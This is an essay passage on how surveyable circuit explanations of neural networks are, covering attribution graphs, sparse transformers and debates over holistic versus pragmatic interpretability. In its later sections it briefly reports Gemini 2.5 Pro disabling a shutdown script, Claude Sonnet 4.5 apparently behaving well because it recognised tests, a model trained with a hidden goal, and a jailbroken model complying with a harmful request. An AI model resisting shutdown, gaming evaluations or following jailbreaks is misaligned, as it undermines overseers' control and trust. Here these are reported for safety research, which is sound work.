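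Several philosophers thought Tymoczko was exaggerating. Paul Teller replied that he had confused a proof with the checking of it. A good mathematician's proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense when it is too hard for most readers, and so is a computer's. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker said that calculation has an empirical side even when people do it by hand, so computers had introduced nothing new. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that our knowledge of the theorem is partly empirical, but said a computer's report can deserve more trust than a person's. Appel recalled that at an early talk, listeners over forty doubted the computer, while younger listeners doubted the 700 pages of hand calculation.

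Teller's reply only partly helps circuit researchers. An attribution graph can be correct even if nobody can read it. But while mathematicians can use a theorem without reading its proof, the main purpose of a circuit explanation is to help someone understand the network, so it largely fails if nobody can understand the explanation itself.

### Checking the steps, taking in the whole and seeing why

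Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko used "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean seeing a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean verifying it step by step. They recommend the philosopher Bassler's distinction between local and global surveyability. A proof is locally surveyable if someone can check each step, and globally surveyable if someone can grasp that the steps together prove the theorem.

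Someone could check all the cases of the four-colour proof and understand that they cover every possible map, yet still not see why four colours suffice. Two decades after the first proof, Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result was "not yet fully understood", although he had helped to find a simpler computer-assisted proof. Georges Gonthier later used a proof-checking program to verify every step of a version of the proof. This removed the remaining doubts about the steps, but the proof still works through hundreds of cases. Size is not the only obstacle. According to Secco and Pereira, the mathematician Swart argued that if this proof fails to explain, so does every proof that works by going through all the cases, even one with few enough to check mentally.

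Creel points out that checking every line of a computer-aided proof could take more than a lifetime, even if each line is transparent by itself. Lipton's simulatability criterion rules out such cases, because it requires that a person be able to step through the model in reasonable time. Lipton also described a simulatable model as one that a person can contemplate all at once, and Creel objects that this is a different form of transparency. She seems right, since a person with a calculator could step through a formula with 500 terms in an afternoon and still have no overall view of how it behaves.

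Attribution graphs cause trouble on both counts. According to Ameisen and colleagues, a full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, and a pruned one often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A researcher who spent one minute on each of 20,000 edges would need 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, to explain a single output token. But *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) puts the time to annotate a graph fully by hand at one to two hours. Researchers who finish in that time have followed the strongest paths and interpreted what they found there, without examining every edge.

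The length of the paths matters as well as their number, because a reader has to interpret every step. For the prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, the average path from the prompt to the output had 3.7 steps in the per-layer graph and 2.3 in the cross-layer graph, which merges some steps.

### What pruning gains and loses

To decide which nodes and edges to prune, Ameisen and colleagues first ignore whether each edge is positive or negative, then scale the edges so that the inputs to every node add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of edge strengths, the total influence of each node on every other is

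B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A covers direct connections, A² covers paths of two steps, and so on. Suppose a feature supplies half the input to a second feature, which supplies 40% of the input to the output. The first feature's influence along this path is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. If it also has a direct edge of 0.1 to the output, its total influence is 0.3. The researchers rank the nodes by this total and keep the highest-ranking ones until they account for a chosen share of all the influence, 80% by default. They then prune the edges in a similar way, keeping about 98% of the remaining influence.

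They published results for four settings on one prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which calls for the completion "SG". Completeness is the average share of a node's input that the graph accounts for, and here pruned nodes count as errors. The last two columns are calculated from the other figures. A graph with n nodes can have at most n(n − 1)/2 connections.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness | Most connections possible | Completeness lost per node removed |
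|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 | 27,730 | |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 | 9,316 | 0.0004 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 1,485 | 0.0016 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 | 351 | 0.0043 |

Reducing the graph from 236 nodes to 137 is worthwhile because it removes about two thirds of the possible connections and lowers completeness by only 0.04. Reducing it further to 55 nodes lowers completeness by another 0.13, but a person could then read every label in one sitting. Going from 55 nodes to 27 lowers completeness by almost as much again, although it removes only 28 nodes. The loss per node removed is about eleven times as large as in the first reduction.

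A reader who spent a minute on each possible connection in a 27-node graph could examine them all in under six hours. But on average, 42% of the input to those nodes would come from sources the graph does not show. This may be acceptable to someone who wants to know the main route from "Security" to the letter S, but the graph would be a poor basis for claiming that no other mechanism contributed to the answer.

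Ameisen and colleagues call their default thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while keeping the graph a manageable size. The method also ranks nodes individually. If one mechanism depends on three strong features and another on fifty weak ones, pruning could leave the first intact and remove most of the second, even if both contribute equally to the output.

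### Supernodes and the published diagrams

Even 55 labelled features are too many for most readers, so researchers group features into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects, or have similar connections, depending on which similarity matters for the mechanism they want to show. They generally want grouped features to support one another and to affect later features in the same direction. They call the process "inherently somewhat subjective" and say it probably loses information.

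Grouping features into boxes hides how many features each box contains. In the acronym example from the National Digital Analytics Group, the box for the initial D contains six features and the box for the initial A only one. When the researchers reversed the activity of the single A feature, the output hardly changed. They had to apply five times as much suppression to see an effect, partly because the box was small and partly because its influence was indirect. A reader who sees two similar boxes would probably expect them to matter about equally.

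The published diagrams also leave out many features. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether these diagrams are sufficient for the behaviour, because the diagrams often omit parts that are "boring" but necessary. The addition diagrams, for example, omit features that mark the prompt as a maths problem. The completeness scores in the table therefore apply to the pruned graphs, not the simplified diagrams that most people see.

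Explanations normally leave out background conditions. An account of a forest fire mentions the lightning but rarely the oxygen, and this doesn't mislead readers, because they already know that fires need oxygen. Readers of a circuit diagram usually don't know what it omits. The omitted parts may also matter for other questions. An engineer who wanted to know when Claude fails to recognise a sum would need the features that mark a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues suggest removing the background in a more principled way, by comparing similar prompts and leaving out whatever is active on all of them. Researchers could then at least list what they had removed.

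### Does grouping discover structure or impose it?

The three features that respond to "digital" play the same role on the acronym prompt, but treating them as one unit would be a bad choice for a prompt where capital letters matter.

Researchers usually test a box by suppressing all its features at once and checking whether later features change as predicted. A box can pass this test without being a real unit. If it contained one important feature and five irrelevant ones, suppressing all six would have the same effect as suppressing the important one alone. It would be more informative to suppress the features separately and see whether they affect the same later features, or to check whether the same group works as a unit on new prompts.

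Automatic methods make the choice of grouping more explicit. *ADAG* (2026) presents a system for describing attribution graphs and acknowledges that nobody knows in advance what makes a good supernode. The system compares features by what activates them and by how they affect the output. Features often have similar inputs but opposite effects, so the system counts any negative similarity as zero and combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either score is low. Two features with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of −0.8 score 0 and are unlikely to be grouped together.

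Other methods rely on different evidence. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) groups features that respond similarly to a set of related test prompts. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* has a language model sort features into groups using written descriptions of them. It annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia prompts this way, a task that would have taken people at least 1,000 hours. *Circuit-Diff* objects that methods that rely on such descriptions inherit any faults in them. If all three methods sorted the features of the same graph into similar groups, that would be good evidence that the groups exist in the network, because each method uses different information.

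The best-known example of grouping concerns attention heads rather than features. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers found a circuit of 26 heads and sorted them into seven roles. In the main roles, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer later heads away from "John", and those later heads copy the remaining name. A person can easily remember this and use it to predict that the answer will change to "John" if Mary gives the drink.

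A list of 26 heads and their connections would be hard to take in, so the grouping is mostly what helps the reader. There is some reason to think that the researchers discovered the roles rather than invented them. Two heads work against the correct answer, and eight are backups that take over when researchers switch off the main copying heads. People imposing a tidy story on the network would be unlikely to include these. But the short version of the explanation leaves out both groups, and someone who knew only that version would wrongly expect the model to fail once the main copying heads were off. The researchers also identified the roles using a single type of sentence, and a head may do something more general on other text.

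### Networks trained to have small circuits

Another approach is to train networks whose circuits are small to begin with. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues describe transformers they trained at OpenAI with almost all weights at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every part of the network and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few dozen connections instead of thousands (OpenAI, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, 2025).

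The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it, holding every other component at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The clearest circuit predicts whether a string in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 9 edges and 12 nodes, each an individual neuron or channel rather than a group. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where that signal selects the matching mark. A reader can check every step, take in the explanation as a whole and see why the model gives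 the right answer.

A second circuit counts how deeply lists are nested, which determines whether the model closes one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding tokens, so the signal weakens as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02, so the model should get the depth wrong in a long list. Gao and colleagues confirmed that it does, even with the whole model running, and found the same weakness in ordinary models of similar ability. Their correct prediction of the model's behavior on new inputs is good evidence that they understood the circuit.

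Even this explanation leaves out most of the circuit. The simplified diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it omits 59 attention channels and neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger can improve both, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable systems. They also expect that complex behaviours would produce "extremely large and complicated circuits", which would again be hard to survey. As an alternative, they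 trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones and translated activity between the two. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Its model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each of its five multi-layer perceptrons, but only 8 in each can be active at a time. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons were enough to preserve 95% of that probability, and switching them off reduced it to about a fifth of its original value. For 14 of 15 other prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough, with a median of 12. However,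 the perceptrons had to be eight times as wide as an ordinary model's to match its predictions. The neuron counts also understate the size of the circuits, because they exclude the attention heads, which are all left in place.

### When small circuits are wrong

A search for the smallest circuit can find one that the network does not use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI experiments with models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the ordinary one, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then tried a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model would have learned this rule from stories, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The circuit for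 the corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

In another test, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. On these, a circuit can succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 circuits that performed well in the search got almost all of these sentences wrong.

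Drori's results do not show that the OpenAI circuits are wrong, because Drori set the deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues held them at their average values. Drori chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, even though they led to circuits of about 100 nodes for the simple task of choosing a pronoun. If so, setting nodes to zero made the explanations easier to survey but less faithful.

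Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They removed one weight at a time from a network, recorded where its predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. They counted a weight as explained only if its rule also held reliably on new text. By this standard, they explained 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, including one of OpenAI's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. They explained about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models.

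## Understanding a whole network and explaining its behaviours one at a time

Someone can follow every step of the circuit that matches quotation marks and still know almost nothing about what else the model does. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that explaining outputs one at a time will not add up to knowledge of how a system works as a whole, and that society needs this knowledge to use AI safely.

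### What makes an explanation holistic

Kästner and Crook object to what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop many separate methods for explaining AI systems, work out who needs an explanation in which situation, and match a method to each case. Zednik's advice about stakeholders is similar. Kästner and Crook accept that the strategy often succeeds. LIME, for instance, has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better, and other methods can identify which changes to a rejected loan application would have led to approval. But none of these methods reveals the system's functional organisation, which consists of the components that matter for its behaviour and how they work together.

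They call an explanation holistic if it captures the entire functional structure of a trained model. The more common terms "local" and "global" mean something else. A local explanation concerns a single output, such as one applicant's score. A global method produces information about the whole model, but this information can be very limited. A partial dependence plot, for example, shows how a model's average output changes as one input changes. A bank could use one to show that risk scores fall as income rises, without learning anything about the steps between income and score. By these definitions, an attribution graph is local. Global weights apply to every prompt, but a list of them would be holistic only if someone could tell from it what the parts do together.

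Researchers can study a system holistically and still take it apart. Kästner and Crook recommend the methods of biologists, who divide an activity into smaller functions, look for the part that performs each one, and then try to put the system back together.

### The argument from safety

Their argument has roughly this form:

1. To use an AI system safely where mistakes are serious, people must be able to anticipate how it will behave on inputs unlike those they have tested.
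2. Testing alone cannot achieve this, because there are far too many possible inputs.
3. People who know a system's functional organisation can predict its behaviour in new situations.
4. Separate explanations of single outputs do not reveal the functional organisation, however many of them people collect.
5. Safe use therefore requires research into the functional organisation of the whole system.

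To support the fourth premise, Kästner and Crook compare explanation methods to instruments in the life sciences. An EEG measures electrical activity in the brain but cannot show the brain's structure. Each instrument detects one kind of information, and researchers need a planned investigation to combine the results. Kästner and Crook use this comparison to criticize methods such as LIME, and they consider circuit research the remedy. But the same criticism applies to circuit research if researchers only collect attribution graphs without working out which parts the graphs share.

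The third premise needs the most support. To predict new behaviour from a mechanism, researchers have to know what activates it, recognise that the new input will do so, and work out the effect. They did this with the circuit that counts nested brackets, correctly predicting errors in long lists. But the prediction also assumes that nothing else in the network will interfere and that the mechanism has no hidden exceptions, as the attention head that responds to years only up to 1986 does. The less of the network researchers have explained, the riskier these assumptions are. That is a good reason to want a holistic explanation, but it also means that knowing part of the organisation supports only tentative predictions.

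The third premise is that knowledge of the organisation is enough for prediction, which does not show that safety requires such knowledge. An operator could instead restrict the inputs a system receives, or have a person check every decision. Kästner and Crook do not claim that their approach should replace testing, and they accept that it may be worth the effort only where the stakes are high. They also cite the human oversight rules in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, but an overseer could know a system's main limitations without knowing its whole organisation.

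### CLIP and the label on the apple

The main example of a failure that ordinary testing missed comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. CLIP may classify an apple as a phone if someone sticks a label reading "phone" on it. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes similar cases, including a dog that CLIP classified as a pizza because the word "pizza" was in the picture.

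A heatmap could show that the label influenced the answer, but not why CLIP relied on the label rather than the fruit. The explanation came from studying the model's internals. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) described neurons that respond to both images and text. If a neuron responds to both a picture of a phone and the written word, later layers cannot distinguish the two from its activity alone. Anyone who knows this should expect a written label to mislead the model.

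They should also expect failures that involve no words. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* attributes the weakness to neurons that generalise across literal and iconic versions of a thing. In one test that The Decoder reports, several dollar signs on a picture of a poodle activated a neuron associated with finance, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. Kästner and Crook imagine a system with a similar weakness scanning for weapons at an airport. Presumably a passenger could hide a gun by attaching the right label to it.

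The CLIP example supports the third premise well, but it does not show that safety requires explaining the whole network. Researchers could explain the failure because they understood one kind of neuron, although most of the model remained unexplained. Someone might have suspected the weakness without looking inside the model, since photographs of signs often have captions that repeat the words on them. Studying the neurons gave researchers a reason to expect the same problem with symbols and drawings.

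### The curve circuit and its hand-built copy

Kästner and Crook's other case is the curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1, which has about 50,000 parameters in five early layers. Its discoverers could still describe its algorithm in a few sentences. The circuit combines Gabor filters, which detect edges at particular angles, into detectors for rough lines, then for clearer lines and early curves, and finally for curves.

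To reach this description, the researchers made pictures that strongly activated each neuron, sorted the neurons into families, and then followed the connections back from the curve detectors towards the input. They also tested a rival explanation, that the neurons recognised a limited set of curved objects rather than curves in general. When they showed the network artificial curves with different colours and fillings, the neurons still responded.

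One researcher then set the weights of a new network by hand to carry out the same algorithm. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the artificial curve neurons responded roughly like the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, one the hypothesis would very probably have failed if it were false. The copy shows that the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves. It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses this algorithm, because two networks can respond alike but compute differently. InceptionV1's own weights are better evidence of that, since the researchers read the algorithm off them before building the copy.

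One such circuit supports only a modest claim about whole networks, because it lies in the early layers and contains at most 1% of InceptionV1's parameters. It is also unusually easy to study. *Curve Detectors*, an earlier article by the same team, describes curve detection as a modest step beyond the edge detectors that researchers widely agree form in the first layer. Researchers can also easily generate artificial curves and specify exactly how tightly each one bends. They cannot do this for the features of a dog's face, which a later layer might have to recognise.

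*Curve Detectors* says that if every neuron were meaningful and their connections formed meaningful circuits, this would open a path to reverse-engineering networks completely. It adds that not every neuron is meaningful. The curve circuit therefore shows that tens of thousands of learned numbers can have a short description, but not that most of a network's numbers do.

### Six worries and the replies

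Kästner and Crook consider six objections. The most obvious is that large models are too complex, since GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. They reply that nobody needs to examine every parameter, because patterns recur. For instance, a family of neurons may detect the same curve at different angles, so one description covers them all. Researchers can also automate some of the work, and a fairly abstract description that stops short of individual parameters may be enough.

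The last part of this reply is a significant concession, because if an abstract and incomplete description is sometimes enough for safety, then safety does not always require an explanation of the entire functional structure. Their position is more plausible if "holistic" describes the direction of the research rather than a standard it must meet.

Another worry is that people lack the concepts to describe what a network does. Kästner and Crook answer that scientists regularly invent concepts, and that biologists have described many unfamiliar systems. A related worry is that networks may not divide into parts with separate functions. Kästner and Crook agree that functions may not match individual neurons or layers, but say that a component can be spread over many neurons and that systems can be decomposable to different degrees. Researchers have to find out by trying how far a particular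 network can be decomposed.

A critic could also say that biology is a discouraging model, because nobody yet understands how the brain works. Kästner and Crook think networks are easier to study. Researchers know the architecture, the training method and every weight. They can also perform any experiment precisely and choose to build networks that are easier to analyse. These advantages are real, but complete access does not guarantee an explanation, as neuroscientists found when they mapped every neural connection in the worm *C. elegans*.

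The fifth objection is that research will be too slow to keep up with new models. Kästner and Crook hope that findings will transfer to new models, since systems that perform the same complex tasks efficiently may come to work in similar ways. They add that slowness could be useful, because if companies had to explain a system to some degree before using it where the stakes are high, politicians and the public would have more time to respond. This second point supports requiring such explanations but doesn't give us reason to expect that researchers will produce them.

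Lastly, knowing how a model works may not help people predict what it will do once it is part of society. Kästner and Crook admit that exact predictions will usually be impossible. They claim only that knowledge of the whole system will generalise better than separate explanations, and that the ability to intervene will help people control models after release. Together, their replies make a good case for attempting this research, but they leave open how close it can come to understanding a whole network.

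### Several mechanisms for one task

A further difficulty is that a network may perform a single task in several ways at once. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that a model's sophisticated mechanisms operate alongside simpler ones, such as memorised text and shortcuts based on shallow correlations, rather than replacing them. It is therefore better to ask which mechanisms perform a given task than how the model works in general.

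Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways working in parallel in Claude 3.5 Haiku on almost every prompt they studied. When the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas promote "Austin" both directly and through the step about Texas. When it recalls that Michael Jordan plays basketball, one path depends on features for Jordan, while another starts from the word "sport" and promotes sports in general. When a user tricked the model into answering a harmful request, some circuits promoted complying while others promoted refusing.

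This makes it harder to get from a correct explanation to a correct prediction. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains a little-known town. The model might have no direct connection from the town to the capital, so its answer would depend entirely on the route through the state. To predict the answer, a person who knows that both routes exist would still need to know whether the route through the state is strong enough by itself. Kästner and Crook could reply that a holistic explanation would include every mechanism and how they combine. But that explanation would be much larger, because ten mechanisms form 45 pairs, and any pair might interact.

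However, one mechanism can also serve many tasks, which makes the whole network easier to understand than if each behaviour had its own. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in some academic citations. In one, Claude has to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. Someone who had studied only sums would therefore already know part of how Claude dates journal articles, but not how it recognises that a citation calls for addition, which Lindsey and colleagues leave as an open problem.

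Separate graphs can hide this sharing. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and grouped 27 features as multilingual. Twenty were active on all three prompts, but only ten appeared in all three pruned graphs. A reader who compared only the graphs would underestimate how much the three computations have in common.

### How much of Claude 3.5 Haiku has anyone explained?

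Lindsey and colleagues present ten case studies on topics including rhyming, arithmetic, medical diagnosis and refusals. In one, they examine a model they had trained to pursue a hidden goal. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

This figure refers to prompts that the researchers chose, not a random sample of what people ask Claude, and they judged which insights were satisfying. It therefore does not mean that a quarter of Claude 3.5 Haiku is understood. The researchers call the published cases existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in a certain context, and say that the selection is undoubtedly biased. Even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In their summary of the work, Anthropic's researchers say they do not understand how models do most of what they do.

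A failure to find something is also hard to interpret. In about half of the poems they examined, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude activated features for a possible final word of a rhyming couplet before it began the second line. Claude may plan only some of its rhymes, or it may have planned the others too and the replacement model failed to capture the features. The same uncertainty limits safety checks. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding nothing dangerous in a model with their method would be only modest evidence that the model was safe.

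Later figures, such as the 15% of nonzero weights explained in one sparse model, use different units, so they do not show whether the quarter has grown. Leo Gao (2025), who worked on OpenAI's sparse transformers, gives a much stricter assessment in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, writing that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest measures anyone has devised.

Gao describes two kinds of measure. In one, researchers replace a feature's real activity with the activity its written explanation predicts, and check whether the model performs as well as before. In the other, they alter whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant, to test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Researchers can score zero on the strongest versions and still have learned something, and Gao says they use weaker versions to measure their progress. Size is evidently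 not the only obstacle, since a January 2026 post that links to Gao's essay presents models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody has yet interpreted.

### There may be no compact whole

Low coverage could be temporary, or there may be no description of a large network that is both complete and short enough for a person to grasp. The circuit for modular addition was compact largely because the task itself is compact. Much of what a language model does has no such compact form. For example, nothing about Texas implies that its capital is Austin rather than Houston, so a model that can name the capitals of 50 states has to store 50 separate facts. A circuit diagram might explain how the model retrieves them, but it could not shorten the list.

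Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) suggests that networks have some legible structure, which contains the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. According to the paper, interpretability research has succeeded by concentrating on the legible structure and has made little progress on the long tail. Lindsey and colleagues likewise report that faithfully describing the mechanisms of the model they studied apparently requires an overwhelmingly large graph.

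Two readers raised related problems in comments on Gao's essay. One argued that no person could hold all the detail of an AI system in mind. Gao could reply that a person needs only the details relevant to one question at a time, but the reader said that to be certain of the answer, the person would have to know that nothing elsewhere in the system undermines it, and so would need all the other details too. The second reader, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might be able to explain a network's behaviour on every small region of its data even though no single explanation covers all the regions.

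None of this rules out objectual understanding, the grasp of how a subject's parts fit together. A geographer can understand a city without knowing every house, and a researcher might similarly know the main kinds of mechanism in a network, which tasks share them and how they usually interact. However, the argument from safety requires more than an overview. People worry most about unusual inputs, and on those a messy rule that rarely matters could determine the outcome. An overview might therefore be valuable without providing the predictions that Kästner and Crook want from it.

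### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Complete understanding may be out of reach, so researchers have to decide what kind of partial understanding to pursue. Neel Nanda, who helped work out the circuit for modular addition, leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. At the end of 2025, the team announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that the team now works on problems that matter directly for making advanced AI safe, and checks its progress on tasks with measurable results. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

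Google DeepMind's researchers spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features. They reduced the approximation error but could not tell how much the reduction mattered. They say they learned much more from trying to use the features. The features helped them discover unexpected things inside models, but simpler methods usually worked better when the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

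Their main example of useful partial understanding is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%, apparently because the model recognised that it was being tested. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction in the model's activity associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%. They learned something important about the model without having a circuit that explains how it recognises tests.

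The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and hypothesised that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They had explained the behaviour well enough to change it without examining any of the model's internal features.

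So the pragmatic approach still aims for understanding. The team suggests testing an explanation by using it to make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively. De Regt and Hills would recognise this as a test of understanding. But the team no longer requires explanations to eventually cover the whole network. In response to the objection that it is just giving up, the team says this may be true in a strictly technical sense.

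Gao still wants to understand networks fully, for two reasons. First, some hypotheses about a model are hard to tell apart by its outward behaviour alone, such as whether or not it is secretly working against its developers. He compares studying behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, which can be misleading, whereas a debugger lets a programmer see at once that several assumptions were wrong. Second, future AI will probably differ from today's models, and people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

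The Sonnet case illustrates Gao's first point. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the direction the researchers subtracted could also contain concepts related to misalignment, so subtracting it might have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts this, but an account of what the direction does inside the model would help to settle the question. Partial understanding showed here that the 0% was unreliable, but did not establish that 8% was the true rate.

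The two sides also disagree about timescales. The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that could help within two to five. It expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models, so methods tested on current models should remain useful. If those systems are very different, Gao's kind of knowledge is more likely to carry over, provided researchers can obtain it in time.

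The two positions are fairly close in practice. The DeepMind team calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and does not want everyone to abandon it. Gao agrees that research needs regular feedback and admits that full understanding might not be possible. They disagree about what counts as progress. Gao counts a simpler and more faithful circuit as progress even if nobody has a use for it yet. He points out that the 2022 circuit for sentences about Mary and John involved over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, while OpenAI's sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the newer work, as he partly concedes, because the researchers trained new models to be interpretable instead of explaining an existing one.

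Pragmatic understanding seems sufficient when people already know what they are worried about and can test the answer. It protects less against failures that nobody has thought to look for, like the label on the apple, and such failures were Kästner and Crook's reason for wanting to understand the whole system. Gao's next goal is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. If researchers succeed, they will have a first indication of whether an explanation of an entire language model can be short enough for anyone to grasp.

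## The feeling of understanding and how circuit stories can mislead

People who grasp an explanation usually feel that its parts fit together. They often take this feeling as a sign that the explanation is right, and they tend to stop investigating once they feel this way. This is a problem for circuit research because researchers have no true account of the network to check a finished diagram against.

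### Trout's case against the feeling

Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to truth. Alchemists surely had it, and so did Ptolemy, who was certain that the earth was at the centre of the universe. Trout thinks the feeling often comes from hindsight bias and overconfidence, which psychologists have measured.

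Before President Nixon's 1972 trip to China and the Soviet Union, psychologists studying hindsight asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. After the trip, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. After three to six months, 84% showed this bias. An explanation also comes after the event, so it can make a result look more predictable than it was.

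In a 1977 study of overconfidence, people named the most common cause of death in the United States and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right 99% of the time but were right only 73% of the time. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1, they were right 85% to 90% of the time. Researchers have found the same overconfidence even in physicists and economists reasoning about their own subjects.

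Trout describes a trick that exposes hindsight bias in conversation. A well-known 1968 experiment found that people are less likely to help someone in need when more bystanders are present. If you tell a colleague that it found the opposite, the colleague will probably explain that result just as easily and call it obvious.

Trout argues that the feeling of understanding does the most harm when it stops people from considering other explanations. Trout concludes that the quality of an explanation depends on its accuracy, not on whether anyone has the feeling.

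The historical examples are the weaker part of this case. Trout also quotes Darwin and Copernicus, who were just as confident and turned out to be right. A list of confident mistakes cannot show how often people have the same feeling about true theories. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Ylikoski (2009) adds that Trout cites no studies of how people judge explanations, and that other psychologists have criticised the methods behind the general findings on overconfidence.

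Ylikoski agrees that the feeling is highly fallible but defends it as a useful signal. Fully understanding almost anything would take impractically long, so people need some indication that they know enough to act. The pleasure of satisfied curiosity also motivates research. Ylikoski treats understanding itself as an ability, which people show by controlling something, predicting what it will do or explaining it to others. They can do all of this without any particular feeling.

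De Regt (2004), in *Discussion note*, replied to Trout and defended a pragmatic notion of understanding. His later article *The epistemic value of understanding* (2009) argues that accurate theories are not enough for science to achieve its aims, because scientists also need theories that are intelligible to them. The two disagree less than it seems. De Regt's notion of intelligibility concerns what scientists can do with a theory, and *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* points out that Trout also identifies understanding by what people can do. Trout seems right that the feeling of understanding is no evidence of truth, and de Regt seems right that people gain no understanding from an accurate theory they cannot use.

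### Why people overrate their explanations

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil provided the evidence about explanations that Trout's argument lacked. *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises their experiments. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. Next, they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

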